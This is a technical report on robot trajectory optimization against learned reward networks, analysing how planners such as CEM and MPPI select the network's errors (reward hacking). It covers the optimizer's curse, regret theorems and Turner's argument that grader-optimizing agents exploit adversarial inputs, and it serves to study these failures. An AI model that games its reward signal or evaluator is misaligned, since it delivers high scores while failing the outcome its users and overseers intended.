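# Trajectory optimization against neural reward networks as a search for adversarial inputs

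## How a robot plans with a learned reward, and what an adversarial input is

Trajectory optimization is the search for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome scores highest. A robot that works from camera images often gets the score from a neural network, called a *reward network*, because nobody can write a formula that turns pixels into a measure of success. The network's scores are estimates, and some are wrong. Some machine learning researchers regard this search as, in effect, an adversarial attack on the network, since it does not distinguish inputs that score high by mistake from those that score high because the robot did the task.

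A robot arm that must close a drawer can plan its motion using a camera, a model that predicts future camera images from planned motor commands, and a network trained on labelled images to tell a closed drawer from an open one. Before the arm moves, its computer generates a few hundred candidate action sequences, predicts the image each would lead to, scores those images with the network, and refines the sequences that scored best. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind for a real arm, with instructions such as "open the right drawer". Its network takes a starting image, a later image and a sentence, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for whether the change between the images carries out the sentence. Crowd workers wrote the training sentences to describe recordings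 of earlier robot motion, much of it unskilled. For positive examples, the researchers paired early and late frames of a recording with its own sentence. For negative examples, they paired the sentence with frames from recordings that had other sentences, or with its own recording's frames in reverse order, so that the network would learn which direction counts as progress.

The user wants the drawer shut, not a high number. In the real-robot trials of *SOLE-R1* (2026), a drawer counts as closed once the robot has pushed it to within about a centimetre of fully shut, a point marked with tape. The *true reward* is a criterion like this, which scores what the designer or user wants. The planner has no access to this criterion.

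Reward networks can be trained on several kinds of data. The simplest is success labels. *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning* (2021) describes a classifier trained on 6,400 labelled images of a robot hand with or without a cube in it, whose confidence then serves as the reward. Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Foresight*, needed only about five images of success for a new task because they had first trained their classifier on many other tasks. Comparisons require less information than labels, only which image is closer to the goal. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model (a network that takes in both images and text) ranks whole sets of images, for instance by how far a drawer is visibly open. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses demonstrations divided into steps, so that opening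 a drawer becomes grabbing the handle, pulling to a target point and holding there. Alternatively, the user provides a picture of the finished task, and the score is the negative distance between that picture and the predicted one, measured between their pixels or between features extracted by a neural encoder. Some recent work prompts a general-purpose model directly. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), the model receives one image from before a drawer is closed and one from after, and must say which side a third image falls on.

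### The planning problem

Write $s$ for the current state or image, $a_1,\dots,a_H$ for the next $H$ actions, $f$ for the dynamics that the planner uses to predict their outcome, and $\hat R$ for the reward network. The planner tries to solve

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\ \hat R\big(f(s,a_1,\dots,a_H)\big).$$

The dynamics $f$ may be an exact physics simulator or a second neural network trained to predict from recorded motion. The outcome may be the whole predicted trajectory or only the last predicted image, which is what Nair and colleagues score. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (Tian, Finn and Wu, 2023) sums a cost over ten predicted frames. For its desk tasks, such as drawer opening, that cost combines the pixel distance to a goal image with the output of convolutional networks that classify success. Many papers minimize a cost like this instead of maximizing a reward. A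 learned cost is a reward network with the sign reversed, and every formula below maximizes a reward.

The true reward does not appear in the expression. The search depends on the task only through $\hat R$ and on the world only through $f$.

### Gradient planners, CEM and MPPI

Abbreviate the whole action sequence as $a$ and its score as $J(a)=\hat R(f(s,a))$. A *gradient planner* starts from a random sequence and repeatedly moves it in the direction in which the score rises fastest:

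$$a^{(k)} = a^{(k-1)} + \alpha\,\nabla_a J\big(a^{(k-1)}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. By the chain rule, the derivative $\nabla_a J$ is the reward network's derivative with respect to its input, carried back through the derivative of the dynamics with respect to the actions. Both parts must therefore be differentiable. Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti (2020), in *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization*, name the usual troubles. The climb may stop at a local optimum, which is why practitioners run it from several random starts, and over long horizons the chained derivatives can shrink to nothing or explode.

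The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) needs no derivatives. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over action sequences, usually with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at the start. In each iteration it samples $N$ sequences $a^{(i)}\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2))$, scores them all, keeps the set $E$ of the $K$ best (the *elites*), and refits the distribution to them:

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac1K\sum_{i\in E}a^{(i)},\qquad \sigma^2\leftarrow\frac1K\sum_{i\in E}\big(a^{(i)}-\mu\big)^2.$$

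As the elites become more alike, $\sigma$ shrinks and the search narrows. The plan is the final mean or, in some implementations, the best single sequence. Ebert and colleagues also resample any sequence whose actions fall outside an allowed range, so that their video model receives only the kinds of actions it was trained on.

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI), in the version of Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, keeps a current sequence $u$ and adds random perturbations $\epsilon^{(i)}\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$ to it. Each perturbed sequence gets a score $J_i=J(u+\epsilon^{(i)})$ and a weight that grows exponentially with that score, and the weighted average of the perturbations updates the sequence:

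$$w_i=\frac{\exp\big((J_i-J_{\max})/\lambda\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((J_j-J_{\max})/\lambda\big)},\qquad u\leftarrow u+\sum_i w_i\,\epsilon^{(i)}.$$

Subtracting the best score $J_{\max}$ leaves the weights unchanged and only protects the computer from numbers too large or too small to store. The full algorithm also charges for large control inputs and smooths the result. The formula has a derivation behind it. Williams and colleagues define an ideal distribution over action sequences, in which each sequence's probability under a base distribution gets multiplied by the exponential of its score over $\lambda$, and the update estimates the mean of that distribution from samples. (It is also a step uphill on a smoothed copy of the score.)

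The covariance $\Sigma$ sets how far MPPI's samples spread around the current plan, and the temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights favor higher-scoring samples. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the best sample gets almost all the weight, and when $\lambda$ is very large, all samples get almost equal weight. Suppose three samples score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. With $\lambda=0.5$ their weights are 0.557, 0.306 and 0.137. With $\lambda=0.05$ the first gets more than 0.997. CEM with two elites would give the first two samples half the weight each and the third none, and it would do the same if the scores were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The effect of a given temperature therefore depends on the spread of the scores, while CEM uses only their order.

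*Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits both methods into one template: sample, score, refit, repeat. With one iteration and the best sample kept as the plan, the template reduces to random shooting. The *search budget*, the number of samples, iterations or gradient steps the planner may use for one plan, varies a great deal in practice. Bharadhwaj and colleagues ran CEM on a toy problem with a much smaller budget than the one in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), which studies planners for image-based models. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) lists settings for MPPI and for a gradient planner that uses Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each coordinate.

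| Planner | Work | Score evaluations per plan | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Bharadhwaj and colleagues | 200 (20 samples, 10 iterations) | 4 elites |
| CEM | Tian, Wen and Li | 9,000 (300 samples, 30 iterations) | 30 elites |
| MPPI | *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* | 9,000 (300 samples, 30 iterations) | λ = 0.5 |
| Gradient planner (Adam) | *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* | 3,000, plus 3,000 backward passes for the derivatives | a batch of sequences at once |

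### Planning again at every step

Robots usually replan as they act. In *model-predictive control* (MPC), the robot plans $H$ actions, executes the first one or the first few, takes a new observation, and plans again. In a typical set-up, from *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), the planner runs three iterations of CEM, executes the first block of two actions, receives a new image, and searches again, for up to 100 rounds per episode. Each search gets a warm start from the previous solution, which is shifted forward by one block and filled in with zeros at the end. Williams and colleagues used MPPI to drive a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track, replanning about 40 times a second. Each round sampled 1,200 trajectories of 2.5 seconds, so with time steps at the same rate, the planner queried the dynamics model about 4.8 million times a second.

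Robots usually replan because their dynamics model makes errors, and a new observation replaces the predicted state before those errors accumulate. Replanning does not correct the reward network's errors. The same network scores every new plan, so a planner that makes a hundred plans over a long episode searches against that network a hundred times instead of once.

### Two senses of "adversarial example"

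In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is a natural input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network go wrong. For an input $x$ and a loss $\ell$ that measures the network's error, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta),$$

where the constraint forbids changing any single coordinate by more than $\epsilon$. The *fast gradient sign method* approximates the answer in one step, $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(x))$. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, use a close variant to produce hard training cases for a dynamics model. The small radius does quiet work in this definition. Since $x+\delta$ barely differs from $x$, the right answer for one should be the right answer for the other, and nobody has to inspect the altered input to know that the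 network erred.

In the broad sense, an adversarial input is any input that somebody found by optimization and that the network wrongly scores high. It doesn't have to lie within a set distance of a natural input. For example, Tian, Wen and Li optimized a mosaic of colour blocks until a standard image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99, although it looks nothing like a cat.

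The claim about planning has to use the broad sense, because a planner starts from random actions and no term in $J$ keeps the outcome near any image from the training data. From here on, an *adversarial input* is an input, found by optimization, that the reward network scores high although its true reward is low. It can arise without anyone intending harm. Without a radius around a natural input to compare against, only an independent measurement of the true reward can show that a high score was a mistake, because a plan that ends in an image unlike any in the training set may still have closed the drawer.

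Unlike an attacker on images, a planner also cannot set pixels directly. It can reach only the outcomes $f(s,a)$ that some action sequence leads to. If $f$ is exact, each outcome is a scene the arm could really produce. A hypothetical example is the gripper blocking the camera's view of the gap between drawer and cabinet. A learned $f$, however, may produce an image that no camera would ever record.

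### The dynamics gap and the reward gap

A plan can therefore disappoint for two different reasons. The predicted image may be wrong, or the network may misjudge a real one. Let $\hat s=f(s,a)$ be the predicted outcome of the chosen plan, $s'$ the outcome that really follows when the robot executes it, and $R$ the true reward. The whole error of the plan's score then splits exactly in two:

$$\hat R(\hat s)-R(s')=\underbrace{\hat R(\hat s)-\hat R(s')}_{\text{dynamics gap}}+\underbrace{\hat R(s')-R(s')}_{\text{reward gap}}.$$

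Say the planner finds a push for which the model predicts a closed drawer, and the network gives the predicted image 0.95. The robot pushes, and the drawer stops four centimetres short. The network gives the real image 0.60. The trial fails the tape criterion, so the true reward is 0. The total error is 0.95, of which 0.35 is dynamics gap and 0.60 is reward gap. With a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, the network would still have given this push 0.60, which is far too high.

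The gaps can also have opposite signs. If the predicted image scores 0.95, the real one 0.20, and the drawer is in fact closed, the dynamics gap is 0.75 and the reward gap is −0.80. The plan's score is then off by only 0.05, although the prediction and the network both failed badly, and success rates alone cannot show these failures.

Much of the published evidence measures only the dynamics gap. Agrawal and colleagues define a "model-simulator gap" as the cost of the outcome in the simulator minus the model's predicted cost. With reward defined as negative cost, this is exactly the dynamics gap. Tian, Wen and Li likewise compare the predicted cost with the same cost computed on the frame that the simulator reaches. Both use distance to a goal image in feature space as the cost, and neither comparison tests whether that distance measures the task correctly. Other results mix the gaps. *iVideoGPT*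 (2024), for example, attributes a weak result on a slide-opening task to both the prediction model and the benchmark's imperfect reward. Unusually, Ebert and colleagues sorted their robot's failures, where they could, into those caused by prediction or planning and those caused by the goal classifier.

Nor are the gaps independent, since the reward network enters both. Its *Lipschitz constant* $L$ is the largest rate at which its output can change per unit of change in its input, so

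$$\big|\hat R(\hat s)-\hat R(s')\big|\ \le\ L\,\|\hat s-s'\|.$$

Couso Coddou and colleagues prove the simplest case, in which the score is the distance to the goal. There $L=1$, so an error in the predicted state can shift the score by no more than the size of that error. With a network where $L=50$, the same error could shift the score by fifty times its size. Smoothing such a network can therefore shrink the dynamics gap without making its scores for drawers any more accurate. If an experiment smooths a reward network, plans with learned dynamics and reports more success, that result alone does not show that the reward gap fell.

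### The claim

Tian, Wen and Li compare planning to attacking a classifier, with the actions corresponding to the image, the goal to the class, and the predicted cost to the classifier's score. Agrawal and colleagues treat it as known that optimizing through a learned model, away from its training data, produces adversarial inputs. Both groups are referring to errors in the dynamics model. This report instead examines the claim that trajectory optimization against a reward network tends to return plans with a large positive reward gap, because the search selects for high scores and plans the network overestimates have high scores.

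The cleanest evidence on whether planners find adversarial inputs comes from experiments with exact dynamics, where the dynamics gap is zero and the reward gap is the whole error. The type of planner may matter. A gradient planner follows the reward network's derivative, which the fast gradient sign method also exploits, while CEM and MPPI use only scores and may miss narrow errors that the derivative leads straight to. Training the network against attacks in the narrow sense protects a neighbourhood of radius $\epsilon$ around natural inputs, but nothing in the planning objective keeps the search inside that neighbourhood.

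## Theory: why maximizing an imperfect reward network selects its errors

The reward network's score of an outcome is the true reward plus an error, $\hat R = R + e$. We assume for now that the planner has exact dynamics, so $e$ is the reward gap. The planner picks the outcome with the highest $\hat R$, which can be high because $R$ is high or because $e$ is. This is true of any imperfect score, with or without a neural network. The true reward of the chosen outcome therefore tends to fall short of its score, which decision analysts call the *optimizer's curse*.

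### The arithmetic of picking the best

Suppose a robot has $n$ equally good candidate plans, so searching among them cannot help. The network's errors on these plans are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Although the network is right on average, the planner chooses the plan with the largest error. The expected size of that error is $m_n\sigma$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The network therefore overrates the chosen plan by an average of about $2.1\sigma$ with 32 candidates, $3.2\sigma$ with 1,000, and $3.8\sigma$ with 9,000, the number of score evaluations that Tian, Wen and Li gave CEM for one plan. This expected error grows slowly, roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

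The errors are probably not independent, because similar plans end in similar images and the network will tend to make similar errors on them. If the 9,000 samples fell into 50 groups with one shared error each, the winner's expected error would be only $2.2\sigma$. CEM and gradient planners tend to increase the error, however, because they move towards high scores as they search instead of drawing candidates independently.

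Now let the plans differ in quality. Their true rewards are normal with standard deviation $\tau$, independent of the errors, and all scores are measured from the average candidate. Given a score $y$, the expected error is a fixed share of it:

$$\mathbb E[e\mid \hat R=y]=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,y.$$

The winner's expected score is $m_n\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$, and it divides in the same proportion. In the table below, the accurate network has $\sigma=0.1$ and $\tau=0.2$, and the poor one has $\sigma=0.2$ and $\tau=0.1$.

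| Network | Candidates | Winner's score | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 32 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Accurate | 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Poor | 32 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Poor | 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

More search raises the true reward in both cases, even when four fifths of the winner's score is error. So the selection argument alone shows that the planner's score is too optimistic, but not that more search lowers the true reward. Multiplying every score by $\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ would remove the optimism but leave the ranking unchanged, so the robot would execute the same plan. Such a correction changes the choice only if the network is less reliable on some plans than on others, and making it requires knowing which ones.

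### What it takes for true reward to fall

Rare errors are enough to make the search fail if they are very large. Suppose the network scores every plan correctly, except that one candidate in 1,000 falls in a blind spot, where any plan scores higher than every plan outside it. Plans in the blind spot are average in quality. The search selects one whenever it samples one, so with $n$ candidates the selected plan's expected true reward is $0.999^n\,m_n\tau$. This is $2.0\tau$ with 32 candidates, peaks at about $2.3\tau$ near 150, and falls to $1.2\tau$ with 1,000. With 9,000 it is practically zero, about what the robot would get by picking a plan at random.

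In general, maximizing an imperfect reward network selects its errors when they have heavier tails than the true rewards, meaning that extreme values are much more common among the errors. The highest scores then consist mostly of error. A network whose output is capped at 1 cannot make unbounded errors, but maximizing it can still select errors if most of the trajectories that score near 1 are overrated.

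Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, have a formula for which mistakes grow. They fine-tuned robot policies against reward models that score camera images. In theory, if the training also penalizes departures from the initial policy, the best policy multiplies each trajectory's initial probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. This has the same form as the ideal distribution that MPPI estimates, with $\beta$ in place of the temperature $\lambda$, so the formula should carry over to MPPI with exact dynamics. For a class of outcomes $c$ with probability $p(c)$, weak optimization gives

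$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)}=\mathbb E[r\mid c]-\mathbb E[r].$$

A kind of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average. In one task, the robot had to open the middle of several drawers. The reward model's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for executions that opened the upper drawer instead, and 0.32 for all executions together. By the formula, both successes and wrong-drawer failures should increase. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

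Under strong optimization, the averages matter less than which outcomes score highest. In a restricted version of the drawer task, training could choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences that drive the policy. In two runs, it concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and success fell. The same reward model can therefore lead to higher or lower true reward, depending on how strongly one optimizes against it.

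Errors can also grow with distance from the training data. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes this for design problems such as protein sequences and robot bodies. A network learns to predict a design's quality from a fixed set of past measurements, and gradient ascent then searches for a better design. Valid designs fill only a thin region of the input space. Outside that region, no data correct the network's overestimates, and gradient ascent moves towards them. To find overrated designs during training, Trabucco and colleagues run 50 steps of gradient ascent from known designs, a technique they take from work on adversarial examples. Their final optimizer runs the same 50-step ascent, so in this setting searching for a better design is the same computation as searching for an adversarial input.

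Maximizing the learned reward can turn such an error into a loss of true reward. Suppose a robot pushes a drawer shut. Let $x$ be how hard it pushes, and let the true reward be $R(x)=x-x^2/2$, because a hard push makes the drawer bounce back open. All the training data have $x$ below 0.2, where $R$ is almost linear, and the network learns $\hat R(x)=x$. Its error on the data never exceeds 0.02. A planner that keeps raising $\hat R$ improves the true reward until $x=1$, where $\hat R=1$ and $R=0.5$. Pushing harder then lowers the true reward, which is back to zero at $x=2$, where $\hat R=2$.

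### Many small errors in one direction

So far, the argument has treated a plan as a single item to draw and score, but a plan is also a long list of numbers, all of which a planner can adjust. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to the combination of many adjustable inputs and a network output that is close to linear over short distances. If an attacker moves each of $d$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the output, and the slopes have average size $g$, the output rises by about $\epsilon g d$. Moves of the same size in random directions partly cancel, so they typically change the output by only about $\epsilon g\sqrt d$. With enough inputs, an attacker can therefore change the output substantially through adjustments that are individually too small to notice.

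An arm with 7 joints and a plan of 12 steps has 84 action coordinates. Suppose the network's error changes by 0.01 per unit of change in each coordinate, increasing with some coordinates and decreasing with others. If the planner moves every coordinate by 0.5 in the direction that increases the error, the error grows by $84\times0.01\times0.5=0.42$. A random move of the same size typically changes it by about 0.05. For a network that outputs numbers between 0 and 1, a search that follows the slope would therefore gain nearly half the scale from an error that has little effect on a search that only tries random plans.

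The planner can exploit this effect far less than an attacker who alters images can. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values. With the same slope of 0.01 for each, changing every value by less than 0.001 would produce the same 0.42. An aligned change to the image has about 222 times the effect of a random one, compared with about 9 times for the arm. A move of 0.5 is also large if commands run from −1 to 1. The slope is unlikely to stay constant over that distance, so 0.42 is better read as an upper estimate than as a forecast.

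A planner also doesn't follow the slope of the error alone. It follows the slope of $\hat R$, which is the sum of the true reward's slope $g_R$ and the error's slope $g_e$. A small step of size $\alpha$ along that sum changes the two parts by

$$\Delta R\approx\alpha\big(\|g_R\|^2+g_R\!\cdot\! g_e\big),\qquad \Delta e\approx\alpha\big(\|g_e\|^2+g_R\!\cdot\! g_e\big).$$

Two unrelated directions in 84 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the product $g_R\cdot g_e$ is usually small. The error's share of the gain is then $\|g_e\|^2/(\|g_R\|^2+\|g_e\|^2)$. This is the same formula as in the selection arithmetic, with slopes in place of standard deviations, and the true reward again rises at first.

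This changes near a good plan, because $g_R$ is zero at the best plan and only the error's slope steers the search there. The planner moves away from the optimum and stops where the slopes cancel, $g_R=-g_e$. How much true reward it loses depends on how sharply the true reward falls off. If the true reward's slope changes by 0.1 per unit in each coordinate, the arm's planner overshoots each coordinate by 0.1, which raises the error by 0.084 and lowers the true reward by 0.042. This loss is mild, but it becomes severe when the true reward is nearly flat for a long way around its optimum and then drops off, or when the error's slope grows as the search leaves the data.

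### Low training error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training the network to a small average error is not enough to avoid these problems. The setting has finitely many states and actions. The error is the average of $|\hat R-R|$ over the training distribution of state-action pairs, divided by the true reward's range. The *regret* of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is how far its total true reward falls short of the best policy's, scaled so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1.

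If the state-action pairs that a high-regret policy ever visits make up less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data, then there is a learned reward for which this policy is optimal and whose average error is below $\epsilon$, as a fraction of the reward range. This learned reward equals the true reward except on the pairs the policy visits, where it takes the highest possible value. It is wrong on less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data, and never by more than the full range, which gives the error bound. The policy is optimal because it receives the maximum reward at every step.

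Collecting better data doesn't always help. Suppose more than $1/\epsilon$ bad policies visit separate sets of state-action pairs. Their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one policy has a share below $\epsilon$, whatever the data distribution. For an average error of 1%, 101 such policies are enough, and a robot arm surely has more than a hundred ways to leave a drawer open. Plans that start from the same position can still count as separate, because a pair includes the action as well as the state.

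Fluri and colleagues also prove that if the training distribution gives every state-action pair some probability, a low enough error guarantees low regret. A one-step choice shows why. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error and $q$ the smallest share of the data that any outcome has. The errors on the best outcome and on the chosen one can then add up to at most $\epsilon/q$, and the regret cannot be larger than that. With 10,000 outcomes in equal shares, this bound guarantees a regret below 0.1 only if the average error is below 0.00001. There are vastly more than 10,000 possible camera images, and no robot's data covers them all. Fluri and colleagues also show that penalizing the policy for departing from a reference policy does not remove the problem in general.

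A planner with exact dynamics produces a policy, so the theorem applies to it if the search comes close to the maximum of $\hat R$. However, the theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that a dangerous reward function can fit the training data within the error bound, but it does not show that training a network on pictures of drawers would produce that function. The construction can also require isolated peaks, which a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant would partly rule out.

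The theorem shows that accuracy on held-out data, the usual reason for trusting a reward network, does not justify that trust. The drawer task is a real example. The reward model of Luo and colleagues ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, which is barely better than chance. Other failures made up at least three quarters of the total and were easy to recognize, so they dominated the average.

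### The argument against optimizing evaluations of plans

*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout), makes a much more general argument. It considers any agent made up of a grader that rates plans and an actor that proposes them solely to get a high rating. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and no realistic grader, human or network, will rate them all correctly. An actor that searches the whole space for the highest rating will therefore end up with a plan that the grader badly overrates. This doesn't require tampering with the grader, which can be a function inside the planner, as a reward network is. Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for a grader nobody can fool and build agents that don't need one. He illustrates the alternative with a child who cares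 about working hard, rather than about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work.

The planning objective $\max_a \hat R(f(s,a))$ fits his description, but the size of the plan space supports his conclusion less than it seems to. If each of the arm's 84 coordinates had just three settings, there would be about $10^{40}$ plans. With independent normal errors, the network would overrate the best of these by only about $13\sigma$, and the true reward would still have risen throughout the optimization. Turner's conclusion also requires that some plans have errors far larger than a normal distribution allows. Adversarial examples make this plausible for neural networks, but they don't show whether a robot's planner would find such errors by evaluating only 9,000 of the $10^{40}$ plans.

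Several readers objected in the comments. One argued that if planning works, people will build systems that search for high-scoring plans, so somebody has to learn how to get the benefits without the danger. They also doubted that fooling a grader of imagined plans has much to do with dangerous actions. This seems right for the robot, because a plan that fools its reward network usually leaves a drawer open and harms nobody. TurnTrout answered that he doesn't object to planning itself, and that open-ended domains are harder to grade because more can happen in them.

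Wei Dai, another participant, pointed out that an agent which ignores most plans still picks the best-rated of those it does consider. Turner replied that he rarely considers more than three plans, and that the risk is a matter of degree. The selection arithmetic supports him, since the best of three is overrated by only $0.85\sigma$. But most of the plan's quality then has to come from whatever proposes the three plans. For instance, a robot could draw them from a policy trained on successful demonstrations, but it would then be limited to plans much like the demonstrated ones.

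Another commenter argued that taking the maximum of uncertain estimates selects for noise, and that a softmax, which spreads the choice in proportion to exponentiated scores, avoids this. MPPI's weights are a softmax. If one sample in 1,000 hits a blind spot and scores 1 while all the others score 0.3, the blind spot gets 0.4% of the total weight at temperature $\lambda=0.5$, but 99.9% at $\lambda=0.05$. Wei Dai had made the same point in general terms, noting that if one option's estimate is far above the rest, a softmax chooses it almost every time. A higher temperature protects against the error but also makes the planner less responsive to real differences between plans.

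For robotics, the most important reply is that a grader can be imperfect as long as the particular search used against it cannot exploit its remaining errors. Whether this holds can be measured for a specific network, planner and search budget, without having to reason about all possible plans.

### Where planning differs from an attack

An attacker on an image classifier maximizes the network's error, while a planner maximizes the true reward plus the error. In the normal model, deliberately choosing the most overrated of 1,000 plans gives an error of 0.32 for the accurate network in the table above. The planner's choice has an error of 0.14 and is also a good plan. This difference grows as the network improves, so the search least resembles an attack when the reward network is already good.

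The attacker also chooses a target that is known to be false. If the goal is to make a picture of colour blocks register as a cat, every success is an error. A planner accepts any high score, correct or not, so the share of errors among its results depends on how hard the task is. Suppose the network wrongly gives a top score to one candidate in 1,000. If one candidate in ten really closes the drawer, about 1% of the top-scoring plans are mistakes. If only one in 10,000 closes it, about 91% are. This is a reason to expect more exploitation on long or difficult tasks, even with the same network and planner.

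A planner can exploit a reward network's errors without any hostile intent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that when an AI system relies on a second, fallible model for oversight or training signals, exploitation is more likely if the main system is optimized for that model's output, and if it has more computation available. A planner optimizes only for the reward network's output, and its search budget is the computation available to it.

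When the dynamics are exact, the planner can only reach physically possible scenes. This rules out most of the patterns that an attacker could paint on an image and the invalid designs that Trabucco and colleagues worry about, but not ordinary scenes that the network misjudges. For example, an arm can open the upper drawer, and on videos from a real robot, the reward model of Luo and colleagues gave such scenes 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all trials of the same policy. Physical constraints therefore probably help more against narrow, pixel-level errors than against errors of meaning, such as confusing one drawer with another.

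Replanning doesn't correct the network's errors, but it can limit the harm they cause when the robot cannot stay in a state the network overrates. An arm that hides the drawer from the camera as it swings past will soon reveal it again, and the planner can continue the task. But if the arm can stop in front of the camera, and the network scores that view higher than a closed drawer, keeping the arm there increases the predicted reward of each new plan.

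## Gradient planners, CEM and MPPI compared as search methods

Gradient planners, CEM and MPPI all maximize the same score, $J(a)=\hat R(f(s,a))$. If each found the true maximum, they would all return the same plan with the same error. In practice, none of them searches that well. CEM and MPPI only sample the score, so they may miss narrow, erroneous peaks that a gradient planner would climb. How much this protects the robot depends on how strongly CEM and MPPI smooth the score.

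### MPPI as a gradient step on a smoothed score

MPPI never differentiates the reward network, but its update is still a gradient step. Leave aside the charge for large control inputs, and let $\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$ be the noise that MPPI adds to its current plan $u$. Define

$$F_\lambda(u)=\lambda\log\mathbb E\big[\exp\big(J(u+\epsilon)/\lambda\big)\big].$$

The expectation is an integral of $\exp(J(z)/\lambda)$ over all plans $z$, weighted by a Gaussian density centred on $u$. Only this density depends on $u$, and its derivative is the density itself times $\Sigma^{-1}(z-u)$. Therefore

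$$\nabla F_\lambda(u)=\lambda\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mathbb E\big[e^{J(u+\epsilon)/\lambda}\,\epsilon\big]}{\mathbb E\big[e^{J(u+\epsilon)/\lambda}\big]}.$$

The fraction is the exponentially weighted average of the noise, which MPPI estimates from its samples and adds to the plan. The update is thus

$$u\leftarrow u+\sum_i w_i\,\epsilon^{(i)}\ \approx\ u+\tfrac1\lambda\,\Sigma\,\nabla F_\lambda(u).$$

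*An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (Jordana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves this identity, and *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang, 2026) derives it another way. The second paper also proves that such steps improve $F_\lambda$ if the expectations are exact and the step is not too large. *Unifying Model Predictive Path Integral Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that policy gradient, a standard way to train policies in reinforcement learning, climbs the same objective if one exponentiates the reward first.

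The temperature $\lambda$ controls the smoothing. When $\lambda$ is large,

$$F_\lambda(u)\approx\mathbb E[J(u+\epsilon)]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}[J(u+\epsilon)]}{2\lambda},$$

so MPPI climbs the average score around the plan, plus a small bonus for places where the scores vary. As $\lambda$ falls, the highest scores come to dominate. Jordana and colleagues compare this to risk-seeking control, which values a chance of a very good outcome above a reliable one. If a reward network's scores are most erratic where the network is least reliable, the bonus pulls the search towards those places.

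### A false spike and a true bump

Suppose the score along one action coordinate has two peaks, far enough apart not to affect each other. One is a false spike of height 2 and width 0.05, $2\exp(-x^2/(2\cdot0.05^2))$, where the true reward is zero. The other is a true bump of height 1 and width 1, $\exp(-x^2/2)$. The planner's noise has standard deviation 0.3. Plain averaging over this noise multiplies the height of a peak of width $w$ by $w/\sqrt{w^2+0.3^2}$, which lowers the spike to 0.33 and the bump to 0.96. The table shows the smoothed score at the centre of each peak for several temperatures.

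| Temperature λ | False spike | True bump |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (plain averaging) | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.97 |
| Near 0 | 2 | 1 |

The bump scores higher than the spike at temperatures above about 0.45. At $\lambda=0.1$ the spike scores far higher, so an MPPI planner whose samples reach both peaks will settle on the spike.

Jordana and colleagues plot a similar case, a cost function with one narrow global minimum and one wide local minimum. Plain Gaussian smoothing makes the two about equally deep and wide, whereas MPPI's objective widens the global minimum until it almost absorbs the local one. They consider this an advantage of MPPI, and it is one if the cost function is correct. In their simulated tests with hand-written costs, MPPI outperformed plain smoothing at making a humanoid robot stand up and a four-legged robot walk. With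 a learned reward, the narrow optimum may be an error by the network, and widening it makes MPPI more likely to find that error.

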